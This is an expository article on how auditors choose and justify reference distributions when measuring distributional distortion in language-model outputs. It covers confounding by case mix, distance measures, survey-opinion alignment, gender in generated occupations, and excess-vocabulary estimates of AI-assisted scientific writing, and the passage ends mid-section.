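# Choosing the reference distribution when auditing language models for distributional distortion

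## What it means for a model's output to be distorted

If you send a large language model the same request for a story a thousand times, some names, plots and phrases will come up constantly, and others rarely or never. An audit for distributional distortion checks whether the outputs, taken together, occur in the proportions they should, not whether a single story is good or a single answer true. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what those proportions should be, because an auditor can judge them only against other proportions, and there is usually more than one candidate.

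A model's output is distorted when its distribution differs from a stated reference distribution. The output distribution is how often the model produces each kind of output over a stated set of prompts and sampling settings. The reference distribution is whatever the auditor compares it with, and "distortion" has no meaning until it is specified. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), for example, uses essays by human writers as its reference. Compared with those, the language models' essays had about half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, which the paper describes as a shift from first-person narrative toward impersonal, academic writing. Compared with academic articles, the same essays might look ordinary or even informal.

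Measuring a distortion is separate from deciding whether it is a problem. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs write like humans?* that some models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people do, and few developers would want to correct that.

The auditor also has to decide what to count. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare many outputs from one model, a participant asked for stories about a boy and his pet and noticed that the plots varied while the boy was always Joe and the dog always Fido. Whether those stories are similar depends on the unit being compared. According to the paper, natural language has no agreed unit of variation, so somebody must choose one, such as a word, a grammatical construction, a character's name, a plot, or an answer to a survey question. The same stories can match human writing on one of these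 units and differ greatly from it on another.

### Outputs, prompts and the mixture of the two

*Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) defines a language model as a probability distribution over texts, built up one word (or piece of a word) at a time. A text's probability is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through a marker that ends the text. Given a prompt x, the same procedure gives a probability for every possible output y, written P(y|x).

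Sampling settings alter this distribution. Suppose the model gives four candidate next words the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Nucleus sampling, or "top-p", keeps only the smallest set of most likely words whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the fourth word drops out and the other three rise to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. Another setting, temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a word. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) set both temperature and top-p to 1, which amounts to sampling the model's full distribution given the prompt. An audit of the same model at other settings examines a different distribution.

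Training matters too, and two kinds of model appear often in this literature. A base model is trained only to continue text, using a very large body of it. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

An auditor rarely looks at one prompt. What usually arrives is a pile of outputs from many prompts, and the frequencies in that pile follow

P(y) = Σₓ P(y|x) P(x).

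The overall distribution P(y) is a mixture of the model's response distributions for each prompt, weighted by how often that prompt occurs. The distribution of human text has the same form. If Q(y|x) is how often people produce y on an occasion x (an assignment, a genre, a question from a friend) and Q(x) is how often that occasion comes up, then Q(y) = Σₓ Q(y|x) Q(x).

So P(y) can differ from Q(y) because the model responds differently from people on the same occasion, because the occasions differ, or both. The model determines only P(y|x), while P(x) depends on who sent the prompts, whether customers or the auditor who assembled a test set.

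Epidemiologists call the mix of patients that a hospital treats its case mix. In an audit of a language model, the case mix of each side of the comparison is the make-up of its prompts or texts by register, topic, user or task. A stratum is a group of comparable prompts or texts, such as all requests for news reports, within which the auditor compares rates.

The mix of requests a model receives is uneven and changes over time. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all usage. This shift in requests would have changed the distribution of a model's outputs even if the model itself had stayed the same.

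### A word that only looks overused

Suppose that both people and the model use a word 40 times per million words in fiction and 5 times per million in technical prose. Fiction and technical prose are registers, or varieties of language tied to a situation and purpose. Suppose also that fiction makes up one-fifth of the human corpus but three-fifths of the model's output, because of what its users request.

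| | Rate in fiction (per million) | Rate in technical prose (per million) | Share of fiction | Overall rate (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human corpus | 40 | 5 | 20% | 12 |
| Model output | 40 | 5 | 60% | 26 |
| Rate ratio, model to human | 1 | 1 | | 2.17 |

The overall human rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12, and the model's is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26. The rate ratio, which is the model's rate divided by the human rate, is therefore 26/12, or 2.17. This comparison is crude, meaning that it doesn't adjust for case mix. The model uses the word at the same rate as human writers in each register, but the crude ratio makes it look as if the model heavily overuses it.

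The false difference can be larger than a factor of two. With these same rates, the crude ratio could fall anywhere from 1/8, if the human corpus were all fiction and the model's output all technical, to 8 in the opposite case. The error can also hide a real difference. If the model used the word at double the human rate in both registers (80 per million in fiction and 10 in technical writing), but only about 3% of its output were fiction, its overall rate would be 12 per million. This equals the human rate, so the crude ratio would be 1.

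The share of fiction depends on how it is counted. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and found that 34% involved a request for fiction. When they kept one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%, because a small group of people asked for stories repeatedly. Suppose, in the example, that everything other than fiction is technical prose and that all conversations are equally long. At 34% fiction, the model's overall rate is 16.9 per million and the crude ratio is 1.41; at 7.1%, the rate is about 7.5 and the ratio is 0.62. The same logs can therefore make the word look overused or underused, depending on whether the auditor counts every conversation or only one per user. Neither share describes ChatGPT's users as a whole, because WildChat is not a representative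 sample of them.

When rates are measured per million words, the weights in the mixture are shares of words, not of prompts. If half the requests are for fiction and half are technical, and stories run to 900 words where technical answers run to 600, fiction supplies 60% of the words. The weights therefore depend partly on the model, which influences the lengths, as well as on what users request. This means the formula separates the model's effects from its users' a little less cleanly than it appears to, and an auditor who counts words should check lengths as well.

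Case mix does not explain every large ratio. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, in a comparison that matched each model text with a human text from the same source document. Both sides had the same proportions of each genre, so case mix cannot account for the excess.

### Confounding

The two-register example is a case of confounding, in which a third factor mixes its own effect into the comparison the investigator wants to make. Hajian Tilaki (2012), in *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies*, gives three conditions for a factor to be a confounder and illustrates them with invented data on vitamins and depression. Of the 1,100 people who take the vitamin, 260 become depressed, compared with 1,220 of the 2,100 who do not. The crude ratio of the two risks is 0.41, an apparent reduction of 59%. The reduction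 disappears when the same people are split by age, since 20% of the young and 60% of the old become depressed whether or not they take the vitamin. The vitamin appears to help because the people who take it are mostly young.

Age meets the conditions because it is unevenly spread between the groups, affects the outcome within both groups, and does not lie on the causal path from vitamin to depression. Register meets the first two in the example, since fiction makes up 20% of one side and 60% of the other and raises the rate of the word on both sides. Whether it meets the third depends on where the extra fiction came from. If users asked for the stories, register is part of the circumstances and confounds the comparison. If users asked open questions and the model turned them into stories, the extra fiction is the model's doing, and adjusting for it would remove part of what the audit is meant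 to detect.

Unequal case mix does not distort a crude comparison when the strata have equal rates. *Direct risk standardisation*, a paper on comparing hospitals, gives the example of one hospital that admits mainly older patients for planned procedures and another that admits mainly younger emergency patients. If the two kinds of patient run the same risk of dying, a crude comparison of the hospitals' death rates can still be fair. Likewise, a word that occurs 12 times per million in every register would show no crude excess, whatever the users requested. The comparison is distorted when a factor differs between the two sides and also changes the rate of the thing counted. Register is likely to be such a factor for linguistic features. Nieth and colleagues explain that a feature can be frequent in a register precisely because the situation requires it.

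Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the problem to a dispute in London in the winter of 1843–44. Chadwick had proposed comparing the health of districts by their inhabitants' average age at death. The actuary Neison objected that no two districts have the same distribution of ages, so the average reflects who lives in a district as well as how healthy it is. He worked out instead what each district's figure would have been with the age structure of the metropolis. This was an early form of standardization, which auditors can now use for language models.

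Adjusting for one factor, such as age, may not be enough. Records of Danish doctors from 1815 to 1870 contain 341 deaths. In 1882 the statistician H. Westergaard calculated how many there would have been if the doctors had died at the same rates as other men of their age. Using national rates he got 301, which makes medicine look like an unhealthy occupation. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside he got 392, which makes it look like a healthy one. The results differed because the doctors had spent about four-fifths of those years in Copenhagen and the towns, and death rates in Copenhagen were far higher than the national ones. Westergaard advised dividing the material further until another division no longer changed the result. This is sensible advice, but it covers only recorded factors, and each division leaves fewer cases in every group.

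### How far apart two distributions are

A rate ratio deals with one kind of output at a time. To compare whole distributions, a common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all the possible outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

Suppose people answer a survey question "yes" 50% of the time, "no" 30% and "unsure" 20%, while a model gives those answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. The differences are 30, 15 and 15 percentage points. The distance is half their sum, which is 30 points, or 0.30. This means 30 of every 100 model answers would have to change for the proportions to match. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

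The same change can look large as a ratio and small as a distance, or the reverse. The word in the two-register example has a crude ratio of 2.17, but the total variation distance is 14 in a million if the only outcomes are "this word" and "any other word". A reader may well notice that a rare word has doubled in frequency, even though the distance is tiny. A shift of a few percentage points in a common answer barely changes the ratio but may affect far more outputs.

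Total variation distance does not protect against confounding. The two case mixes in the example, 20% and 60% fiction, are 0.4 apart. Even if the model matched human writers exactly within each register, the distance between the pooled outputs could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, depending on how much fiction and technical prose differ in whatever the auditor counts.

### Three references

Auditors can choose from three main kinds of reference. A whole-corpus reference consists of frequencies in a large body of text, regardless of genre or prompt. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, for example, compares model-generated text with a held-out portion of Wikipedia. A register-matched reference is human text in the same register as the model's output. Nieth and colleagues, for example, compare generated news with BBC news. A prompt-conditioned reference is what humans wrote when given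 the same prompt, context or task as the model. Reinhart and colleagues, for example, gave a model roughly the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with the human one.

In the two-register example, a whole-corpus reference gives the ratio of 2.17, while a register-matched reference gives 1 in both fiction and technical prose. A prompt-conditioned reference could still reveal a distortion, because a register itself contains different kinds of text. Suppose the word appears mostly in fantasy, and the model's users mostly want office comedies. A rate of 40 per million across all the model's fiction then matches the human rate for fiction in general but is too high for the stories those users requested.

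## Settling what question the audit is to answer

"Is this output distorted?" can stand for at least five questions, and each requires its own reference distribution. Engineers' gender shows how they differ.

| Question | Reference it requires | For engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model reproduce its training data? | Frequencies in the text the developer trained it on | Women's share of the engineers in that text |
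| Does it write as people do in the same situation? | What people write in the same register, or for the same prompt or task | Women's share in profiles that people write on the same request |
| Does it describe the world accurately? | Measurements of the world, such as employment statistics or disease rates | Women's share of working engineers |
| Does it meet a chosen ideal? | A distribution that somebody has stated and defended | 50%, if the ideal is equal shares |
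| Has it changed from an earlier version? | The earlier model's outputs for the same prompts | Women's share in the earlier model's profiles |

Whole-corpus, register-matched and prompt-conditioned references are mostly useful for the second question, and differ in how closely they reproduce the model's situation. An auditor can use a corpus to answer the first question only if the developer trained the model on it. For an image generator, the equivalent would be the captions of its training images.

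### One model, several verdicts

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations and compared them with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women were 15% of engineers in the official figures and 78% of the engineers that Google's Gemini 2.5 generated. With only two categories, the total variation distance is the difference in women's share, so Gemini's engineers were 0.63 from the actual workforce and 0.28 from equal shares.

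Gemini fails both tests, but other models could pass one and fail the other. A model that made 15% of its engineers women would match the workforce exactly but miss equal shares by 0.35, and a model that made half of them women would do the reverse. More samples would make the estimates of these distances more precise but wouldn't settle which distance matters. A model that wrote only male engineers would be just 0.15 from the workforce, closer than the model with equal shares, so an auditor who cares whether a group is missing entirely needs to check for that separately.

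The other references could also give different verdicts. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the open model OLMo 7B with its training text and found that the base model followed the text's proportions of men and women closely, though it lowered women's share in every occupation. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined a data set for instruction tuning, a later stage of training OLMo models, and found that most of 284 occupations appeared mainly with men. A model can therefore match its training data closely and still be far from equal shares of men and women.

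People's beliefs about occupations differ from both the training data and the workforce. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write stories about workers in 106 occupations. All ten produced more women than either US labor statistics or people's ratings of how male each job seemed. But when the researchers ranked the occupations from most to least male, every model's ranking agreed better with the ratings than with the statistics. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) had also found that models followed beliefs more closely than labor statistics. Neither result quite answers the second question in the table, because rating how male a job seems is different from writing a story about someone who does it. The newer models had also shifted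 a long way toward women since GPT-2 XL, which gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist.

The audit's purpose partly determines which reference distribution to use. Someone who generates fictional employees to test pension software needs groups to appear in the same proportions as in the workforce, while a publisher of children's books about careers may want equal proportions. The rest of the choice is a value judgement. For example, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) measured the correlation between a model's use of female pronouns for an occupation and women's share of its workforce. A correlation near 1 is desirable if the auditor wants the pronouns to reflect the workforce, but not if the auditor wants them to be independent of it.

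### Testing against a known distribution

To measure exactly how well a model has learned a language, an auditor would need the true probability of every sentence in it. Nobody has these probabilities for a natural language, because a corpus is only a sample and people constantly produce new sentences. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by creating an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output, generated at a temperature of 0.85, as the language. The true probability of a sentence is then the probability this model assigns to it.

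They then drew a million sentences from this language, trained new models on them, and tested the new models on 500,000 further sentences. For each sentence x they calculated

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x),

where p_L is the true probability and p_M is the new model's estimate. With natural logarithms, a sentence that the model makes ten times too improbable has an error of about −2.3.

The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences. Some average shortfall is mathematically certain, because any imperfect model will, on average, give too little probability to sentences drawn from the true language. The more informative findings are that the underestimates were worse for rarer sentences and that they persisted during training. After about five passes through the training sentences, one model reproduced their probabilities almost perfectly, but its errors on new sentences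 remained. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the errors at first, then stopped helping.

LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words and word pieces, up to 30 times per sentence. The model gave the garbled versions too much probability. The missing probability had gone to a wide range of strings that the language almost never produces, not to common sentences.

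These models were small by current standards, so the size of the errors may not carry over to larger ones. The artificial language also came from the same kind of network as most of the models that learned it, which should have made it easier to learn than English. Still, the study gives auditors reason not to assume that a good match on common outputs means a good match on rare ones.

### Choosing a population and a distance for opinions

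For an opinion question, the reference is the spread of answers in a population that the auditor has to choose. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with the US public and with 60 groups within it, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. It applied Pew's weights to the human answers, to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents, and took each model's distribution from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. A model's score depends on the population it is compared with. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 against liberals and 0.661 against people who called themselves very conservative.

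The auditor also needs a distance. Santurkar and colleagues decided against total variation because survey answers often have an order. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that runs down through "a fair amount" to "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Both are at a total variation distance of 1 from the population, although the first is much closer in meaning. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W, counts how many steps along the scale the probability has to move, which is one step for the first model and three for the second. For a question with N possible answers, the agreement score is

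1 − W / (N − 1),

averaged over the questions. The first model scores 0.67 and the second 0. For answers with no natural order, such as religions, the number of steps means nothing and total variation is a reasonable choice.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) still use this approach in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, which compares three models with 63 demographic groups in the United States, Poland and China, using international opinion data from the World Values Survey. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents less closely than American or Polish ones, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model most resembles the population of the country where it was developed.

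### Describing a group and answering as its members

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three ways to get a distribution out of a model. Each model was told which group to imitate. The methods were to ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer, to ask it to write out 30 answers as if sampling from the group, and to take the probabilities it gave the answer letters. The figures below are average total variation distances from the real group's distribution, so lower is better.

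| Model | Stating percentages | Writing 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The letter probabilities did worse than giving every answer an equal share, which scores 0.363 and requires no knowledge of the group. Across the five models in the study, the distance was 9% to 44% larger when a model wrote out answers than when it stated percentages. Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Even when they told a model the exact bias of a coin, its probabilities for heads and tails did not match that bias.

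Part of the gap comes from sampling only 30 answers, since 30 random draws from the real distribution would still be 0.115 away from it on average. The paper's definition of the gap doesn't subtract this sampling error. Even so, an audit of a model that will stand in for survey respondents has to test the answers it gives as a respondent, because a model can state accurate percentages and still give answers that don't match them.

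### Agreement that comes from even answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that a model can seem to agree with a group for reasons unrelated to the group's opinions. They used the letter-probability method to test 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau demographic survey, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

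All the models tended to favor whichever answer was labeled A. Reversing "male" and "female" could change whether GPT-2 appeared to overrepresent women. To remove such effects, the researchers asked each question with the answers in many different orders and averaged the results. The base models' averaged answers were then close to uniform for every question. People do split almost evenly on sex, but most say no when the survey asks whether they gave birth in the past year. Instruction-tuned models gave less even answers, but these were generally no closer to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

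A model that answers almost uniformly will seem close to any group whose answers are evenly spread. Suppose a model gives each of four answers 25% of the time. One group splits 30, 25, 25 and 20%, and another splits 70, 10, 10 and 10%. The model's total variation distance is 0.05 from the first group and 0.45 from the second, although it has no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Base models had seemed closest to people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and these groups had the most even answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent poorly, had some of the least even answers.

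Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with the answers in different orders and reported that the results held up. This check addresses the preference for A, but it doesn't rule out evenness as the explanation.

The later work by Meister and colleagues partly answers this objection. All five of their models beat the uniform baseline both when they stated percentages and when they wrote out 30 answers, so models do have some information about groups that letter probabilities miss. But those models were instructed to imitate a group, and in some tests were also given examples of its answers. The objection still applies to letter probabilities from a model with no such help. Meister and colleagues also found letter probabilities concentrated on one or two answers, which seems to conflict with the earlier paper but can be consistent with it. If a model always picks A, its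 probabilities are completely concentrated for any one order of the answer options and completely uniform once the orders are averaged.

An auditor can guard against this by shuffling the answers and scoring both the model and a uniform distribution against every group. If the model does no better than the uniform distribution, its ranking of the groups probably reflects how evenly each group's answers are spread.

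### When equal shares are a justified target

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "target" for a distribution that somebody has adopted as the standard for a stated use. A uniform target, which gives every outcome an equal share, is easy to defend for shuffled answer letters, because if the auditor assigns the answers to A, B, C and D at random, a model that responds only to their content will choose each letter about a quarter of the time.

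A balanced test set gives a similar justification. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) used questions for which each option was correct equally often, and measured how far models' choices were from uniform. On one set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B was 0.41 from uniform because it gave one of the two answers 91% of the time, and its accuracy was 59%. Bhatt and Ivanova then subtracted the model's average preference for each answer, estimated from 100 other questions. This removed nearly all the imbalance and raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, which is good evidence that the imbalance was an error. But if "no" had been correct for 70% of the questions, a perfect model would have been 0.20 from uniform, so a uniform target would have counted against it.

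Equal shares are much harder to justify when there are many valid answers of unequal merit. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make 4,442 "random" choices, 30 times each. They counted a model as biased on a prompt if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. Asked for a random popular butterfly, one model said "monarch" every time. The word "random" is some reason to expect variety, but the auditor still has to decide which butterflies belong on the list and whether an obscure one should come up as often as a famous one.

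The researchers then put the same choices into everyday situations, and on average only about a quarter of the biases persisted. The bias towards the monarch butterfly persisted in 93% of the situations. In one of these, the user wanted a recommendation for a well-known butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Giving everyone the same good recommendation is not obviously a fault. Unlike a request for a random number from 1 to 10, which has a clear uniform target, a request for a butterfly, a novel or a holiday destination has no such target until somebody supplies a list and a reason to weight its members equally.

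Equal shares for groups of people raise a similar problem, because each group's share depends on how the auditor draws the categories. With three religious categories (Christian, Muslim and Hindu), equal shares give Christians a third of the characters. Splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants raises their share to a half, although the population has not changed.

Zheng and colleagues made this point and tested how much the choice matters. They asked six models to invent characters in 12 places and six roles and to state each character's race, religion and sexual orientation. They scored the results with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The six models' overall scores against population shares ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. Replacing population shares with equal shares changed the score for an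 individual combination of place, role and attribute by about 0.3 on average. The changes partly canceled out, so the overall scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.07. An auditor who reported only the overall scores would miss most of the effect of changing the target.

An auditor who uses equal shares should at least say so. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a study of image generators, declares a target, such as equal numbers of men and women among pictures of librarians, before generating any images. Declaring a target lets others challenge it, but doesn't justify it.

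### Whether models should match people at all

The case for matching human frequencies is strongest when the model stands in for people, as in a simulated survey, because its answers are then meant to resemble theirs. There is also a case for it in ordinary use, since a model's answers to subjective questions can influence its users' beliefs, as Santurkar and colleagues point out. They found that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, although the country was divided. By comparing a model with human frequencies, an auditor can detect this kind of narrowing without deciding which opinion is right. The comparison can also show when a well-meant ideal has led to unrealistic output. Van der Linden and colleagues recall that Google's image generator once produced historically implausible pictures of people of color as Nazi soldiers.

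But human frequencies include much that few developers would choose to reproduce, such as obscenities or, in an example from Santurkar and colleagues, racist views. A model that matched people perfectly on factual questions would repeat their mistakes. No single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. And matching human frequencies across thousands of conversations may be of little use in any one of them. A person who asks for medical advice wants the best available answer, and a model that sampled faithfully from human answers would sometimes give a bad one.

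A related objection applies to using accurate statistics about the world as the reference. Zheng and colleagues asked six models 30 times each for a chief executive in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the population. Zheng and colleagues argue for using the population figure unless the purpose is to simulate the workforce. They reason that the model is inventing a character, not sampling a real executive, and that the workforce figure partly reflects discrimination and unequal access to the job. But a reader could reasonably take "a CEO in the United States" to mean a typical one, which would favor 33.0%. Zheng and colleagues accept that others may reject the premise behind their choice.

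Much of this dispute is about whether a reference is a goal or only a baseline for measurement. Van der Linden and colleagues call the labor statistics a "descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal", and Santurkar and colleagues offer their survey scores as a way to find problems and warn against optimizing them indiscriminately. An auditor can likewise report a model's distance from the public without claiming that it should be zero.

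That position becomes harder to hold once a developer trains a model to reduce the distance. Czolgowski and Iyasele did this with Bielik-11B, a Polish model, using survey answers from the five groups it matched worst. The model improved on all five, and its average distance from them fell by 16.8%. But its worst-matched groups, which had all been American, were now all elderly Chinese. The choice of training groups had also affected which groups the model represented badly.

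## Comparing with a whole corpus

Comparing a model with a whole corpus takes little work. The auditor chooses a corpus, counts the same features in it and in the model's output, and compares the rates. The features are usually words, although the same arithmetic works for grammatical constructions. If p is a word's rate in the model's output and q is its rate in the corpus, the frequency gap and the rate ratio are

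δ = p − q and r = p / q.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) use both the gap and the ratio, and define a word's rate as the share of texts that contain it at least once. The two measures can disagree, much as the ratio and the total variation distance did in the two-register example.

The gap favors common words because it can't be larger than p. A word that appears in 1% of a model's outputs has a gap of at most 0.01, even if people never use it. The ratio favors rare words because p can't exceed 1, which limits r to 1/q. If a word is found in half of all human texts, its rate can at most double. The ratio is also unstable when q is close to zero, and infinite when the word is missing from the corpus. To avoid dividing by zero, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess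 vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, adds one to the number of texts containing the word and one to the total.

Word counts from model output and a corpus are hard to compare fairly because a long text is more likely than a short one to contain any given word. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, had a model write abstracts averaging 420 characters, and 21% contained the Korean verb for "be confirmed". When the same model wrote abstracts averaging 690 characters, about the length of real ones, 41% did, though the two sets also had different titles.

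Boilerplate can also distort the comparison. Kobak and colleagues had to remove copyright notices, citation instructions and similar text from about 270,000 abstracts. Lee found that "conclusion and suggestions" was 33 times as common as expected in a year before ChatGPT existed, because some journals had started printing section headings in their abstracts.

### When a whole corpus suits the question

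A whole corpus is a natural reference for testing whether a model reproduces its training data. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* makes this comparison with Wikipedia for models trained on the same collection. The models wrote without prompts, so no user influenced the topics. If a model had written too many biographies, it would have failed to reproduce the corpus, and adjusting for topic would have hidden that failure. The same test is difficult to run on a chatbot, because users choose the topics and the developer may not publish the training text.

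A whole corpus also suits questions about change over time, provided the texts come from the same source each year. For most other questions, case mix can make the result meaningless. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts based on real biomedical ones, then compared their word rates with those in several human corpora. The figures are occurrences per million words, and PubMed is an index of biomedical papers.

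| Word | ChatGPT's abstracts | PubMed abstracts | News and transcripts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patients | 4,417 | 4,776 | 131 | 23 |
| delves | 183 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.16 | 14 | 1.5 |

ChatGPT appears to use "patients" about 190 times too often when compared with Wikipedia, but slightly too rarely when compared with PubMed. It uses "boasts" 34 times as often as people do in PubMed, but less than half as often as they do in the news. Its rate for "delves" is more than 200 times the human rate in all three corpora, so that result doesn't depend on which one is used. Trying several corpora is an easy way to find out which results are this robust.

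### Forecasting human text

Researchers often compare whole corpora to estimate how many scientists write with AI. This work, known as excess-vocabulary research, compares a year's papers with a forecast of how people would have written them without AI. The idea comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

Kobak and colleagues applied it to 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they projected the change between 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024. The earlier version gives the rule as

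q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0).

If 4.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 4.5% in 2022, its expected rate for 2024 is 5.5%. An observed rate of 9% would be a gap of 3.5 percentage points and a ratio of 1.64. When a word was becoming less common, the rule keeps its 2022 rate, which makes the estimated excess smaller. In the real data for 2024, "delves" had a ratio of 28 and "potential" had a gap of 5.2 points.

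A word can have a large excess for reasons other than AI. "Zika" had a ratio of 40 in 2017 because of the epidemic. Kobak and colleagues therefore separated content words, such as "masks", from style words, such as "notably", which fit a paper on any subject. The excess words during the COVID pandemic were almost all content words, whereas 379 of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words.

Each abstract counts only once per word, however often the word appears in it. So if AI is the only reason that "potential" exceeded its forecast by 5.2 percentage points, it must have affected at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a set can raise this minimum. A set of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common ones gave 13.4%. The published estimate of at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024 is the average of the two.

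Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, derive a higher minimum from the same information. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI, and m the share of those that contain the word. The observed rate is a mixture,

p = (1 − β)q + βm, so β = (p − q) / (m − q).

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't be more than 1. Therefore

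β ≥ (p − q) / (1 − q).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a forecast of 33%. The gap is 0.17, which gives a lower bound on AI use of 0.17/(1 − 0.33), or 0.25. The bound is higher than the gap because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and the gap leaves them out.

The bound would equal the true share only if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these". Holzwarth and colleagues got closer to that condition by using larger sets of words, since nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one word from a large enough set. But if the set is too large, nearly every human-written abstract contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. They used the highest bound that was still reasonably precise as their estimate of the true share. For December 2025, this estimate was 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

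A full paper counts toward the 89% figure if AI-associated vocabulary appears anywhere in it, so the figure doesn't mean that AI wrote 89% of the text. For 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

Holzwarth and colleagues also tested the procedure on simulated data and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But they took the human word rates from simulated human text, so they did not have to forecast them. The test is good evidence for the algebra but provides little evidence about whether people would really have used "these" in 33% of abstracts.

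### From published papers to a model's habits

Excess-vocabulary research infers AI use in published papers. It does not audit a model. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

p − q = β(m − q),

so the gap depends both on how many authors use AI and on how often their AI-assisted abstracts contain the word. The gap of 0.17 for "these" is consistent with 25% of abstracts being AI-assisted and all of those containing the word. It is equally consistent with 68% being AI-assisted and 58% of those containing it. And m combines many models and prompts with whatever the authors changed afterward.

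Lee's study shows that word use in published papers can differ widely from that of particular models. Lee had five models produce 1,437 Korean abstracts under various instructions. The word for "structural" appeared in about 2% of published abstracts in 2019 and 15% in 2026, but no model used it in more than 6% of its abstracts under any instruction. The models' word use also varied with the instructions. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna used the verb for "suggest" in 27% of the full-length abstracts it wrote from titles, but when it polished existing abstracts, the share rose only from 9% to 11%.

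An auditor who generates the outputs knows that all of them came from the model. In the formula, β is 1 and m is the measured rate, so the auditor doesn't need a lower bound. Separating style from content still helps, as does a forecast when the human reference is a few years old.

Published lists of "AI words" are less useful because they go out of date. Lee tracked 33 words associated with models from 2024, including "delve", in the English abstracts of Korean journals. The share of abstracts with at least one of these words rose from 10% before 2023 to 41% in 2025, then fell to 32% in 2026, while words associated with newer models kept spreading. An auditor should therefore identify each model's overused words separately.

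### Testing the forecast on years without AI

Lee states the assumptions that lead from an excess of words to a minimum level of AI use:

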